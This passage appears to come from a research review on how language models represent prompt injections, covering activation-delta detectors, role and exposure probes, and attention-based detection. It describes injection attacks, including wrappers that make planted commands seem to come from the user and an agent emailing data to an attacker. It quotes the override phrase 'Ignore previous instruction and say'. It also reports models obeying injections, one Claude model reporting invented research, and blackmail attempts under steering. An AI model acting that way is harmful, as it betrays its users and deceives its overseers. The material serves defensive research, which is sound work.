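1. Put the user's request into a template that asks the model to list each request it has received and will carry out. The template ends with the words "All requests that I am going to execute now are:".
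2. Run the model up to the last token of the template, before it writes anything, and save that token's vector at every layer.
3. Do the same with the user's request followed by the outside text, which may or may not contain an injection.
4. Subtract the vectors saved in step 2 from those saved in step 3. Abdelnabi and colleagues call the result an activation delta.

They then tried two ways of telling clean text from poisoned text. The simpler one is a linear probe on the delta at a single layer, which they trained on 418,110 clean examples and as many poisoned ones. The other is a learned distance. A small network $E$ turns the activations into a list of 1,024 numbers, and training adjusts the network to reduce

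$$\max\left(0,\ \lVert E(a_{\text{user}}) - E(a_{\text{clean}})\rVert^2 - \lVert E(a_{\text{user}}) - E(a_{\text{poisoned}})\rVert^2 + 0.3\right)$$

where $a_{\text{user}}$ stands for the activations after the user's request alone, and the other two for the activations after clean and poisoned text. This pulls clean text close to the user's request and pushes poisoned text away from it. To classify a new text, one checks whether its distance from the user's request exceeds a threshold.

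In most models, the linear probes were nearly perfect from about a quarter of the way through the layers. The test attacks included jailbreaks and harmful instructions, neither of which appeared in the training data.

| Layer | Mistral 7B | Llama-3 8B | Mixtral 8x7B | Phi-3 3.8B | Phi-3 14B | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.701 | 0.738 | 0.829 | 0.724 | 0.616 | 0.668 |
| 7 | 0.984 | 0.955 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.968 |
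| 15 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.994 |
| 23 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| 31 | 0.999 | 0.972 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.994 |

These are AUROC scores. Llama-3 70B has 80 layers, and its score slipped to 0.933 by the last of them.

Abdelnabi and colleagues say they don't know what the deltas capture. It could be the meaning of the tasks or something structural, such as an instruction in an unusual place. They think the good results in early layers may point to structure. Another of their tests suggests that later layers capture something more. They took questions that injections had instructed Phi-3 3.8B to answer and worked them into clean passages as ordinary prose ("you may be wondering..."). The probe barely distinguished the clean passages from the injected ones at layers 0 and 7, where it scored 0.618 and 0.577, but it scored about 0.99 from layer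 15 on.

### What a large distance means

In one test of TaskTracker, the user asked for two things, such as an answer to a question and a summary. The distance between the model's activations before and after the outside text stayed small when the text was clean and grew when it was poisoned, even though every training example had only one user task. TaskTracker therefore isn't just counting tasks. Two requests from the user don't look like an attack, because both are already in the activations before the outside text arrives.

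Abdelnabi and colleagues also reran the attacked prompts without the template and had GPT-4 judge whether the model had carried out the injected task, refused it, or shown no sign of noticing it. The average distances were similar in all three cases. A large distance therefore shows that the model has processed some text as an instruction, but not that it will follow it.

However, the distance depends on how the user frames the text. When the user asked Mixtral to summarise old chat logs, which are full of instructions, the average distance was 1.15. When the user added an emphatic warning not to follow anything in the logs, it fell to 0.54, about the same as for clean text. So the measure doesn't simply detect imperative sentences either.

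The label "executed" doesn't show whether the model also did the user's task. In one printed reply, the model wrote the Python function that the injection seems to have requested, then explained why a method of exchanging encryption keys is secure, which is probably what the user had asked. GPT-4 was told to look only for the injected task, so it marked this reply as executed, and it would have done the same for a reply containing only the Python function.

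The template is also a complication because it asks the model to list all of its requests, which could bring both tasks together at the token where the activations are read. If a decoder found both tasks there, they might be present only because of the question. Abdelnabi and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mistral 7B without the template, and the linear probe still scored between 0.995 and 0.999 at the layers they tested from layer 7 on. Detecting an injection evidently doesn't require the template, but they didn't test whether the user's task would be equally visible without it.

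### Why detecting drift doesn't settle the question

Suppose a model's state consists of two numbers. The first measures how strongly the model represents the user's task, and the second measures how strongly it represents the injected task. Before the model reads the email containing the injected task, its state is (1, 0).

| Illustration | State before the email | State after the email | Difference |
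|---|---|---|---|
| Clean email | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Injection, coexistence | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Injection, replacement | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |

A probe trained to tell clean emails from poisoned ones needs only the second number of the difference. That number is 0 for the clean email and 1 in both other rows, so the probe would flag both with equal confidence. The learned distance can't reliably separate coexistence from replacement either. The replacement row is further from the clean row than the coexistence row is (1.41 against 1), but real distances also vary with the wording and length of the injection, so a large distance wouldn't be evidence of replacement.

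The first number of the difference is 0 if the user's task survived and −1 if it didn't. But TaskTracker's training labels mark only whether the text was poisoned, and nothing in the training leads the probe to use the part of the state that identifies the user's request.

A decoder trained to read the user's task from the deltas could give exactly the wrong answer. Under replacement, the delta contains the user's task with a minus sign, because the method subtracted an earlier state that contained the task. The decoder could pick that up and report the task as present when it is gone. Under coexistence, the user's task cancels out, so the decoder would find nothing. The same problem affects Abdelnabi and colleagues' plots, where attacked runs with one user task form a different cluster from those with two. The plots show differences from the earlier state, so the clusters don't establish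 that the user's tasks were still represented after the attack. Testing that requires looking at the later state by itself.

### A probe for which task wins

*Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?*, a study from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, comes closer. It trained linear probes at each layer to distinguish runs where a model did the original task from runs where it did the injected one. The signal the probes found generalised across models, injection templates and several benchmarks, and the study also used it to steer models.

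This has an advantage over detecting injections because, if both groups of runs contain an injection, the probe can't tell them apart just by detecting one. But the probe shows only which task the model carries out, and that could be clear under either hypothesis. Here is another invented example, again with the user's task first and the injected task second. The probe's score is the second number minus the first.

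| Illustration | Model does the user's task | Model does the injected task | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | (1.0, 0.6) | (0.6, 1.0) | −0.4 and 0.4 |
| Replacement | (1.0, 0.0) | (0.0, 1.0) | −1 and 1 |

The probe separates the outcomes perfectly in both rows, so AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, would be 1 in either case. Telling the rows apart would require measuring each task separately in the runs where the model follows the other one.

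The probe may be detecting the model's upcoming output rather than its tasks. Just before a model acts, its activations contain information about the words it is about to write. A probe that detects an upcoming call to the sending tool would predict the outcome well without showing whether the request for a summary was still present in the activations.

### What else a probe might be reading

Probes learn whatever separates their training examples, which is sometimes something very simple. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, examined probes that detect whether an AgentDojo agent has just read an injection. They used the training method from *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026). Under the usual evaluation, these probes scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on six open models.

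Kale and Vishwanath then trained a classifier without using the models' activations. Its inputs were seven numbers, such as the step the agent had reached and the length of the latest tool output, and it scored between 0.91 and 0.98. It could score this high because the usual evaluation takes its negative examples from other moments in the same attacked runs. Injections tend to arrive at predictable moments and make the tool output longer, so a classifier can do well by learning when they usually arrive.

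A fairer comparison is with a "clean twin", the same moment of the same task without the injection. Against clean twins, the usual probes' median AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.87 in applications they were trained on. At the default threshold, they flagged 80% of the clean twins as attacks. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an injection.

Adding clean twins and harmless lookalikes to the training data mostly solved this. False alarms fell to 17% and 11%, and the AUROC against clean twins rose to 0.98. So the activations contain information about the injection itself, but the original probes had learned easier cues. The improved probe might still rely partly on details such as the attacker's bank account number, which AgentDojo reuses. Its labels also record only whether the model has read an injection, which would be true whether the attacker's task replaced the user's or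 coexisted with it.

Appearance can mislead a probe too. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, showed the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B screenshots of web pages, some of which had a banner with a malicious instruction. A probe distinguished these from clean screenshots with an AUROC of 0.998. They then replaced the text of the banner and kept its position, font and colour:

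| What the banner contained | AUROC against clean screenshots | AUROC of the real attack against this banner |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| No text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe scored gibberish as high as the real attack. It scored harmless instructions somewhat lower, so it may have detected a little of the attack's meaning. That difference is quite uncertain, because the test set had only 20 attacked screenshots and the harmless instructions came from a pool of five.

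Li, Fan and Zhuang also tested injections in a page's text, where four numbers about the step and the prompt's length gave a perfect score of 1.000. But one of the four was the difference in length from the clean version of the same prompt, which is zero for every clean prompt and positive for every attacked one. The probes also generally ranked harmless text of similar length above the actual injection, which is stronger evidence against them than the perfect score.

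TaskTracker is less exposed to some of these problems. It compares two states from the same conversation, so position in the conversation can't reveal the answer, and Abdelnabi and colleagues included longer clean passages in their tests to rule out length as an explanation. Yu and colleagues' probe, which classifies a command as an instruction or data, also still worked when they controlled for length, position and format. But both probes are about the injected text, and neither measures whether the user's task is still present in the activations.

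A decoder for the user's task could also rely on shortcuts. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, a probe predicted very accurately how far a robot had got with its task ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is perfect). When the researchers changed the instruction from putting a pear on a plate to putting an apple there, but kept the same camera image, the probe's output barely changed. It had probably learned to predict progress from the image alone. An email assistant's decoder might similarly learn that invoices usually come with requests for a summary, and then report the summary task in any run that contained an invoice, whether or not the model represented that task.

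### The test that would decide it

To find out whether the user's task survives, one could train a decoder to recognise it in clean runs and apply the same decoder to hijacked ones. For the email assistant, that might work as follows:

1. Choose several user tasks, such as summarising, translating and listing dates, and pair each of them with every email. The email then gives no clue to the task.
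2. Run the assistant on the clean emails. At each layer, train a decoder to identify the user's task from the pre-action token after the assistant has read the email.
3. Check the decoder on new emails and new wordings of each request.
4. Plant the same injection in the emails, and keep the runs in which the model is about to forward the file.
5. Apply the decoder to those runs without retraining it, and compare its accuracy with that on clean runs.

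*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) uses a similar design for robots. It keeps the scene fixed, changes which object the instruction names, and trains a probe to identify the object in the current instruction.

If the decoder remained accurate on hijacked runs, the strict version of replacement would be wrong for those models and layers, because the user's task would still be part of the state from which the model acts. This result wouldn't distinguish coexistence from merging, since the user's task would be present in either case. If accuracy dropped to chance, the task might be gone, but there would be several other explanations to rule out first.

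One possibility is that the decoder had learned to recognise the next action instead of the task. In clean runs, a model about to summarise begins differently from one about to translate, but this difference would disappear in any run where the model was about to forward a file. Choosing user tasks that call for the same next step avoids this problem. For example, every task could require the assistant to open a second email first.

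The model might also represent a task differently when another task is present. Li, Campbell and colleagues found that models represent a task differently when they do it alone than when it is part of something larger. A decoder trained only on single tasks could therefore miss a task that is present alongside another. Researchers should also test the decoder on runs in which the user openly asks for both the summary and the forwarding, and on runs in which the model reads the injection but ignores it. If the decoder works on both and fails only on hijacked runs, it becomes much more plausible that the attacker's task has replaced the user's. Researchers could then train a new decoder on the hijacked runs to see whether the user's task is still there in another form.

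Searches of preprints from 2025 onward found no study that runs this test. At least the first half of it should be feasible. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) trained classifiers to tell which of five categories of system prompt a model had received. Across 14 models, they were right 97.8% of the time on average, compared with 21% for guessing, and they worked at every layer. The study used only 19 different prompts, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise individual prompts rather than categories. Accuracy was also high at layers where the prompt hardly changed the overall arrangement of the model's states, which is a reason to interpret decodability cautiously.

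A positive result in hijacked runs would call for the same caution, because the decoder might be picking up inert task information, which Li, Campbell and colleagues found at tokens throughout the context. A more demanding test would use their patching method. It would take the state from just before the model forwards the file, put it into a prompt that has an email but no request, and check whether the model starts to summarise the email, forwards the file, or gives some probability to both. If the model gave the summary substantial probability, the user's task would be present in a form the model can act on. A failure would be harder to interpret, since some task vectors transfer poorly even without an attack.

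## Does a hijacked model take the injected instruction for the user's own?

Ye and colleagues provide the best support for the merging hypothesis, in which the email assistant mistakes the line about contracts.pdf for another request from its user. They argue that models identify who is speaking mostly by how the text sounds and only weakly by the tags around it.

### How a role probe works

Ordinary conversations are poor training data for a probe that detects roles. Text inside user tags also reads like a user's text, so a probe could learn to spot questions and requests and ignore the tags. Ye and colleagues got around this by using passages that nobody had written for a chatbot:

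1. Take 250 passages from large collections of web text.
2. Make five copies of each and put every copy inside a different role's tags: system, user, the model's reasoning, the model's reply, and tool output.
3. Run the model on all the copies and save the residual stream at each token of the passage, leaving out the tags themselves.
4. At each layer, train a linear classifier to tell from a single token's vector which tags surround it.

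The classifier gives each role $r$ a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot h_t + b_r)}{\sum_{r'} \exp(w_{r'} \cdot h_t + b_{r'})}$$

Ye and colleagues call the classifier's probability for the user role "Userness" and its probability for tool output "Toolness". The copies contain the same words, so during training the classifier can use only differences caused by the tags.

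They then ran the probes on a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The user's messages averaged 74% Userness with the correct tags and 75% with no tags. A probe that had learned only the effect of tags should have had no signal to use without them. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model encodes "tagged as user" and "sounds like a user" in the same or overlapping ways.

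For prompt injection, the important case is the one where tags and style disagree. They took 200 real conversations, put everything inside tool tags, and measured the user's messages again on four models:

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
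| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Changing the tags lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 points. Charles Ye, the first author, commenting online as charlescye, suspects that models learn much of their sense of roles before they are trained to follow instructions, and that later training has trouble overriding it.

The table probably overstates how completely the tag is overridden, though. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so a strong user score pushes Toolness down even when the tool score is also high. With three roles, for example, scores of 4 for user, 2 for tool and 0 for assistant give 87% Userness and 12% Toolness. The tool score is still well above the assistant's, and a separate yes-or-no probe for tool tags might easily detect the tag. So the model could still encode that the text came from a tool.

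The readings are also less extreme in an actual attack. Ye and colleagues planted commands in Wikipedia pages that an agent fetched, in an attack that also imitated the model's own reasoning. The commands averaged 51% Userness and 33% Toolness, which looks more like ambiguity about their source than a clear misattribution to the user.

### From sounding like the user to obeying

Ye and colleagues tested whether Userness is related to the attack's success. They had an agent, gpt-oss-20b, summarise a web page that contained a malicious command to upload a file of secrets. The command stayed the same, but they wrote 212 different wrappers to put around it. Some wrappers stated a source in plain words, such as "The following text is from the user". Others used the headers that other models use to mark a turn in a chat, and some gave no hint of a role.

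They measured Userness only on the command's own tokens, so the measured words were the same every time. Wrappers that declared the user as the source made up 24% of the set and all of the top 5% by Userness. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack's success rate rose almost steadily with Userness, from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest. Userness still predicted success after they accounted for the role that each wrapper declared, so the probe picks up more than the declared role.

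The effect is large and appears before the model starts writing its next turn, but the evidence comes from one 20-billion-parameter model and one kind of command. The scoring also covered only whether the agent sent the file, so it didn't test the merging hypothesis's prediction that an agent with high Userness readings sends the file and then delivers the summary as well.

### Does the measured role cause the compliance?

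A probe can predict an outcome without measuring its cause. In a post, Mogford, who tests AI systems for weaknesses professionally, compares this to a thermometer, which predicts who is ill even though cooling it doesn't cure anyone. Mogford reproduced the main results on a single consumer graphics card and then tried to find out whether the probe measured the cause or only predicted the outcome.

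Mogford tested the attack that imitates the model's reasoning, using 16 harmful requests to gpt-oss-20b. With the imitation, 12 of the 16 succeeded. After a rewording that kept the content but dropped the style, 4 did. Steering the model along the probe's direction on the reworded versions raised the probe's reading to about 0.93, the level of the successful attacks, but still only 4 of 16 succeeded. This looked like clear evidence that the direction tracks the attack's success without causing it.

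To check the method, Mogford built a second direction from the difference between attacks that had succeeded and attacks that the model had refused. If steering could change this model's decisions at all, that direction should have done it. With it, successes fell from 4 to 3 among the reworded attacks, which is the wrong way, and from 12 to 10 among the imitations. The check did not show that steering could change the model's decisions, so the earlier null result meant little.

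Patching the whole internal representation of the reworded text into the successful runs cut the success rate from 75% to 25%, but so did a random change of the same size. Mogford reached no verdict, but had two reasons to lean towards the view that the role probe picks up something that accompanies success without causing it. About 95% of the difference between the imitation and the reworded text lay outside the directions that the probe uses, and the probe stopped predicting success once the style was held fixed.

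charlescye replied that this matched the team's own experience. Their early steering results had looked good and then turned out not to be robust, and the probe's direction is a downstream measurement of the model's sense of role, not the thing that drives behaviour. The causal claim in the paper rests on the wrappers instead. They change Userness while the command stays the same, and the model's compliance can't have caused a reading taken before it acted. That leaves the possibility of some third factor behind both. Such a factor would have to vary with the real tags when the content is fixed, respond to fake declarations of a role, and influence compliance, and Ye argues that anything fitting this description is either the role itself or a component of it.

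The argument is good, but it depends partly on a broad definition of "role". The wrappers with the lowest Userness include ones that put the command inside what looks like a logged tool call. A model might ignore such a command because it looks like a record of something already done, regardless of who wrote it. If that counts as part of role, then the claim that role confusion causes injections comes close to meaning only that models follow text that looks like an instruction.

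A follow-up steering experiment in July 2026 gave more direct support. It measured how a command's activations changed when the header declared the user instead of a tool, then added that difference at the command's tokens in layer 11 of gpt-oss-20b. On pages whose header declared a tool, this raised attack success from almost zero to nearly 80%, well above what a random direction achieved. On pages whose header declared the user, subtracting the difference reduced attack success to almost zero. The difference also includes anything else that changed between the two headers, but the results suggest that something close to perceived role helps cause compliance, at least in this model.

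Even if that's right, it doesn't establish that the model merges the two tasks, because a user's second message can add to the first or replace it. "Also forward the contracts" keeps the request for a summary in place, while "actually, forget that, just forward the contracts" cancels it. A model that takes the planted line for its user's latest message could read it either way. Several of the wrappers imitate the start of a fresh user turn, which makes it quite natural to read the line as a replacement. So role confusion explains why the model accepts the attacker's task, but not whether it keeps the user's task or drops it because the user seems to have moved on.

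### Signs that models register the injection

The strict form of merging also implies that the model detects no conflict, since it takes the injected instruction for its user's own. Some evidence against this comes from *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, the paper whose training method Kale and Vishwanath criticised. There, Dong and colleagues trained linear probes to predict "exposure", meaning whether the latest tool result contained an injection, regardless of whether the model then obeyed it.

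The experiments covered eight open models on AgentDojo, from one with 2 billion parameters to Kimi-K3, which has 2.8 trillion. The probes were trained on 8 combinations of attack, office environment and system prompt, and the hardest test used 16 combinations in which all three were new. On that test, AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979. Probes pointing in random directions averaged between 0.46 and 0.59.

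Kale and Vishwanath showed that some of that score comes from the timing and length of injected tool results, but they still found a strong signal with better training data. Dong and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B with attacks that another language model had rewritten until they worked, and the probes still scored at least 0.99. The signal also appears in two Qwen models before any training as assistants, with scores of 0.964 and 0.945, so it seems to arise in pretraining and doesn't depend on safety training.

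When Qwen3-8B processed transcripts of other models' runs, a probe on its activations detected the injections about as well as those models' own probes did. Exposure to an injection is therefore probably best thought of as a property of the text that any competent model's activations will reflect. Whether the attack will succeed is harder to predict from activations. Probes that Dong and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B to predict success scored between 0.825 and 0.891 on new data.

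### Naming the risk and acting anyway

A signal in the activations might never affect what the model thinks about, so it helps to look at the reasoning that models write before they act. Dong and colleagues collected 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had just received an injection and the probe had flagged it. They gave GPT-5.4 the reasoning and the action from each turn and had it sort them:

| What happened in the turn | Turns | Share |
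|---|---|---|
| The reasoning recognised the risk, without an effective defence | 298 | 47.0% |
| The reasoning never discussed the risk | 196 | 30.9% |
| The reasoning recognised the risk and the action was safe | 140 | 22.1% |

The top row includes turns in which the model carried out the attacker's task or took a step towards it. When the model's reasoning mentioned the risk, the model still failed to defend against it effectively about two thirds of the time. These turns are hard to reconcile with strict merging, because a model that writes about untrusted content, or about a conflict with its original task, has noticed that something is wrong.

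The middle row fits merging better, but also fits other accounts. In 26 of those turns the model wrote no reasoning, and in the rest it may have detected the injection without writing about it. The shares also may not hold for other models. Qwen3-8B was the easiest of the eight to hijack, the turns come from two of the hardest settings, and the sample excludes injections the probe missed.

Dong and colleagues also tried to identify what their probes had detected. They wrote 128 candidate statements, put each at the start of the model's reasoning as a question with answers A and B, and measured the probability of each answer. They swapped the order of the answers to cancel any preference for one letter. They then checked which answers tracked the probe's score and predicted exposure. The general statement that a prompt injection was present never ranked first. For Qwen3-8B, the best match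 was "A tool output contains a directive about how I should respond", and the model's answers to that question alone separated injected from clean moments with an AUROC of 0.947.

This result is hard to reconcile with merging, because the most easily hijacked model in the group could identify, when asked, that the directive was in a tool's output. The question itself introduces the idea, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model had considered the directive's source unprompted, but it does show that the information was available to it.

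For Kimi-K3, the best match was a statement about being on the verge of following embedded instructions instead of the user's original task. The best matches for Gemma-4-31B and GLM-5.2 also concerned influence on the planned response. Attackers hijacked these three models least often, in 1.6% of attacked runs on average, compared with 13.6% for the other five. Dong and colleagues suggest that an injection signal protects a model when the signal is tied to planning the next action. This is only a hypothesis worth testing, because the comparison covers just eight models that differ in many other ways.

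### Recognition that stays out of the reply

There is one published case in which a Claude model recognised an injection and didn't mention it. It comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. The lens turns a vector from the middle of the network into a list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to say, either next or later on. It starts from the average effect that a small change at layer $\ell$ has on the final layer, at the same position and all later ones:

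$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

The average is over 1,000 ordinary prompts, and $W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to turn its last vector into a score for every token. Averaging makes the tool useful here because it picks out what a vector generally makes the model more likely to output, including things the model never outputs.

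The case is from a test of Claude Opus 4.5 in which an automated auditor invited the model to search for anything it was curious about. The model chose recent research on the inner workings of AI models. The auditor returned made-up results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models. At a position inside those results, the top words in the lens included "fake", "injection", "false", "fraud" and "poison". The model's reply didn't mention the results or any suspicion about them, and reported invented research progress instead.

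So a model can register an injection without mentioning it in the output, and reasoning that doesn't mention an injection is not strong evidence that the model missed it. But this is a single transcript in which the model wasn't hijacked, and the planted text was false news with no command in it. The paper also doesn't test whether the "injection" signal caused the omission, though it ran that kind of test in a different scenario. There, removing words like "fake" and "fictional" from the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The same test could be done with injections, ideally in runs where the model goes on to obey one.

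### The same command, to run or to summarise

Yu and colleagues tested whether probes could tell a command to execute from the same command presented as data, which is a different task from detecting that a text contains an injection. They used the paired prompts described earlier, with 60 commands and six sets of wordings. Even in the strictest test, the probes reached an AUROC of about 0.92.

It matters for merging that both versions arrived in the user's message, with the same tags and the same wording for the command. The probe therefore couldn't use tags or wording to tell them apart and had to rely on what the user wanted done with the command. So, at least in short prompts like these, models represent a command's role in the task as well as whose voice it seems to be in.

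In another test, Yu and colleagues mixed commands from three sources and removed the information identifying the source from Qwen's activations. The AUROC for distinguishing instructions from data fell only from 0.972 to 0.958. Qwen appears to encode a text's source largely separately from whether the text should be acted on.

They also applied the direction for instruction versus data, without retraining it, to 192 AgentDojo runs, half of them hijacked and half resisted. It was close to useless at layers 4 and 8, but at layer 24 it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.835. This may reflect a weak kind of merging, in which an injection succeeds when the model's state comes to represent the planted command as an instruction to carry out. The experiment doesn't distinguish this from another explanation, that by layer 24 the model is already preparing to carry out the command and the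 direction detects that preparation.

### How a command can seem both foreign and the user's

These findings look contradictory only if they all measure the same thing, and they don't.

| Property | What the probe learned to tell apart | Where it read the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Role | The same web text inside different tags | The text's own tokens |
| Exposure | A tool result with an injection, or without one | Around the start of the model's turn |
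| Authority | The same command, to execute or to summarise | Just before the model answers |

A role tag doesn't always show whether a command has the user's authority. A user might paste a suspicious email into the chat and ask whether it's a scam. The email, which may contain an injection, is then in user tags, but its commands have no authority. Conversely, in an AgentDojo task in a transcript from Dong and colleagues, the user asks the agent to read a file of notices from a landlord and follow the instructions in it. Those instructions come from a tool but have the user's backing. If an attacker adds a command to that file, the agent has to work out which command the user meant it to follow, and the role tag doesn't distinguish them because both are in the same tool output.

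A model could therefore give a planted command the weight of a user's request and also register that it looks suspicious. Ye and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing two ways to resist an injection, perceiving the text's true role and recognising a known pattern of attack. They argue that current models mostly rely on the second. If so, a strong exposure signal wouldn't show that the model has identified the text's role correctly. When models resist injections better after being told to look out for them, charlescye similarly finds it unclear whether they perceive roles better or just spot text that looks out of place.

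One of AgentDojo's standard attacks claims to be a message from the user, gives the user's name, and asks the agent to do one thing before returning to the original task. An agent could know that this message arrived in a tool output and still believe the user wrote it, as someone might believe a forged note from their boss. It would then take the injected instruction for the user's own without confusing the tags, and a role probe wouldn't necessarily detect the mistake.

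The strict version of merging, in which the model sees nothing competing with its user's wishes, does not fit many of Qwen3-8B's turns. A weaker version, in which the model gives the planted command some of the trust due to a user, has decent support in gpt-oss-20b. These results come from different models in different set-ups, and it would be much better to take both measurements from the same hijacked runs. An easy first step would be to record whom Qwen3-8B's reasoning names as the source of the command in the 298 turns where it recognised the risk. The existing labels count both "The user also wants me to send this, which seems risky" and "this page is trying to make me send something" as recognition, but only the first is merging.

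### Recognising an attack is not remembering the task

Recognising an injection doesn't necessarily show that the user's task is intact, because planted commands can be recognisable by themselves. An exposure probe's training labels, like TaskTracker's, also don't refer to the user's request. Some of the turns from Qwen3-8B may involve a comparison with the user's task, since a stated conflict with that task was one of the things that counted as recognition.

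The Opus 4.5 transcript has the same gap, because Gurnee and colleagues list words about fraud and injection from inside the fake results but don't report whether words about the search were still present nearby. Even the absence of search words wouldn't prove much, because the lens never captured more than a tenth of the variance in the activations. Recognising the injection also didn't lead to a good answer in that run, since the model left out the fake results but made up others.

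The user's task is easier to trace in one failure that Dong and colleagues print from tests of their defence, which starts the model's reasoning with a warning about injected tasks. The user had asked for the best-rated French restaurant in Paris that was open on Sunday. Qwen3-8B restated that request in its reasoning, picked a restaurant, and wrote that it would provide the details. It then sent an email to the attacker's address with the subject line the attacker wanted. The body contained the user's request and the restaurant's rating, address and opening hours.

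Here the attacker's task determined which tool the model called and where the message went, but the text came from the user's task, so the user's task still had some influence on the output. However, the defence had told the model to identify the original request, so the model had written that request out only a few lines earlier. Without that reminder, the output might have shown no trace of the user's task.

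## Does attention move away from the user's instruction?

Attention heads carry the user's request forward to the next action, so one way to test for abandonment is to check whether they still attend to the request when an attack succeeds. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found in *Attention Tracker* that some heads shift attention from the user's instruction to the injected one during an attack, which they named the distraction effect. Later work finds a larger shift when the attack succeeds. But the user's instruction still receives some attention even then, and a loss of attention is weak evidence that the model has abandoned the task.

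### The distraction effect

Hung and colleagues measured attention from the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer. For each head, they added up the weights on all the tokens of the instruction $I$:

$$\mathrm{Attn}^{\ell,h}(I) = \sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i^{\ell,h}$$

Here $\alpha_i^{\ell,h}$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to token $i$. In Llama-3 8B, this sum was lower when the data contained an injection, mainly in certain heads in the early and middle layers. Attack types that succeeded more often lowered the total across all heads more.

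Most heads change too little or too erratically to be useful for detection, so the method averages over a selected set $H$ and flags a prompt when the result, called the focus score, is low:

$$FS = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{(\ell,h) \in H} \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell,h}(I)$$

To select the heads, Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and gave the model an instruction to say a particular word. They ran each sentence as it was, and again with "Ignore previous instruction and say" and another word added at the end. They kept a head if

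$$\mu_N - k\sigma_N > \mu_A + k\sigma_A$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the head's attention to the instruction, $N$ marks the normal prompts and $A$ the attacked ones. The default for $k$ is 4, so a head qualifies only if its attention drops by much more than it usually varies. In this invented example, two of four heads qualify:

| Invented head | Normal mean (SD) | Attacked mean (SD) | Normal mean − 4 SD | Attacked mean + 4 SD | Kept |
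|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 (0.03) | 0.25 (0.04) | 0.48 | 0.41 | Yes |
| B | 0.50 (0.02) | 0.15 (0.03) | 0.42 | 0.27 | Yes |
| C | 0.40 (0.05) | 0.30 (0.05) | 0.20 | 0.50 | No |
| D | 0.10 (0.01) | 0.20 (0.01) | 0.06 | 0.24 | No |

The focus score falls from 0.55 to 0.20, which is easy to detect, but the two heads that lost the most still give the instruction a fifth of their attention. Across all four heads, the average falls only from 0.40 to 0.225, and head D attends to the instruction more than before.

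Head A's attention to the instruction could have dropped even if its match with the instruction didn't weaken, because attention weights are shares of a total. Suppose the instruction's raw weights, before the model scales them to sum to one, add up to 6 and all the other raw weights add up to 4. The instruction's share is 60%. If the injected text adds another 14 to the total, the instruction's share falls to 6/24, or 25%.

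The detector worked very well on short prompts. On five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, its AUROC was at least 0.99 on one benchmark and at least 0.97 on another. In Llama-3 8B, the rule kept about three of the 1,024 attention heads (0.3%). Those heads scored 0.986 on the second benchmark, compared with 0.821 for an average over all heads.

That second benchmark, called deepset, contains prompts but no user instructions, so Hung and colleagues put "Say xxxxxx" in front of every prompt as a stand-in. On a small Qwen model, they also tried other stand-ins, including "asfdsasd" (AUROC 0.967) and "today is tuesday" (0.965). Neither of these strings gives the model a task, so the drop in attention can't be a sign that it abandoned one. Injected commands seem to draw attention away from whatever text stands in the instruction's place.

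### Presence and control

Most detectors are built to flag an injection whether or not it controls the model. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (October 2026) compared five internal signals on the same prompts and separated the attacks that worked from those that didn't. They ran 2,000 attacks on each of two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, in a format that labelled the user's task and the external content. As judged by language models, Qwen followed the injection in 800 cases and Gemma in 569.

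Gupta and Tembey then measured how well each signal separated the two groups of attacks from the same 1,000 harmless prompts. The attention score was one minus the instruction's share of the attention that selected heads gave to the task and the external content together. Of the other signals, one came from a probe trained to recognise injected prompts from the final token, and three adapted the exposure probe, the role probe and the Jacobian lens. These are the AUROC scores:

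| Signal | Qwen, attack succeeded | Qwen, attack failed | Gemma, attack succeeded | Gemma, attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
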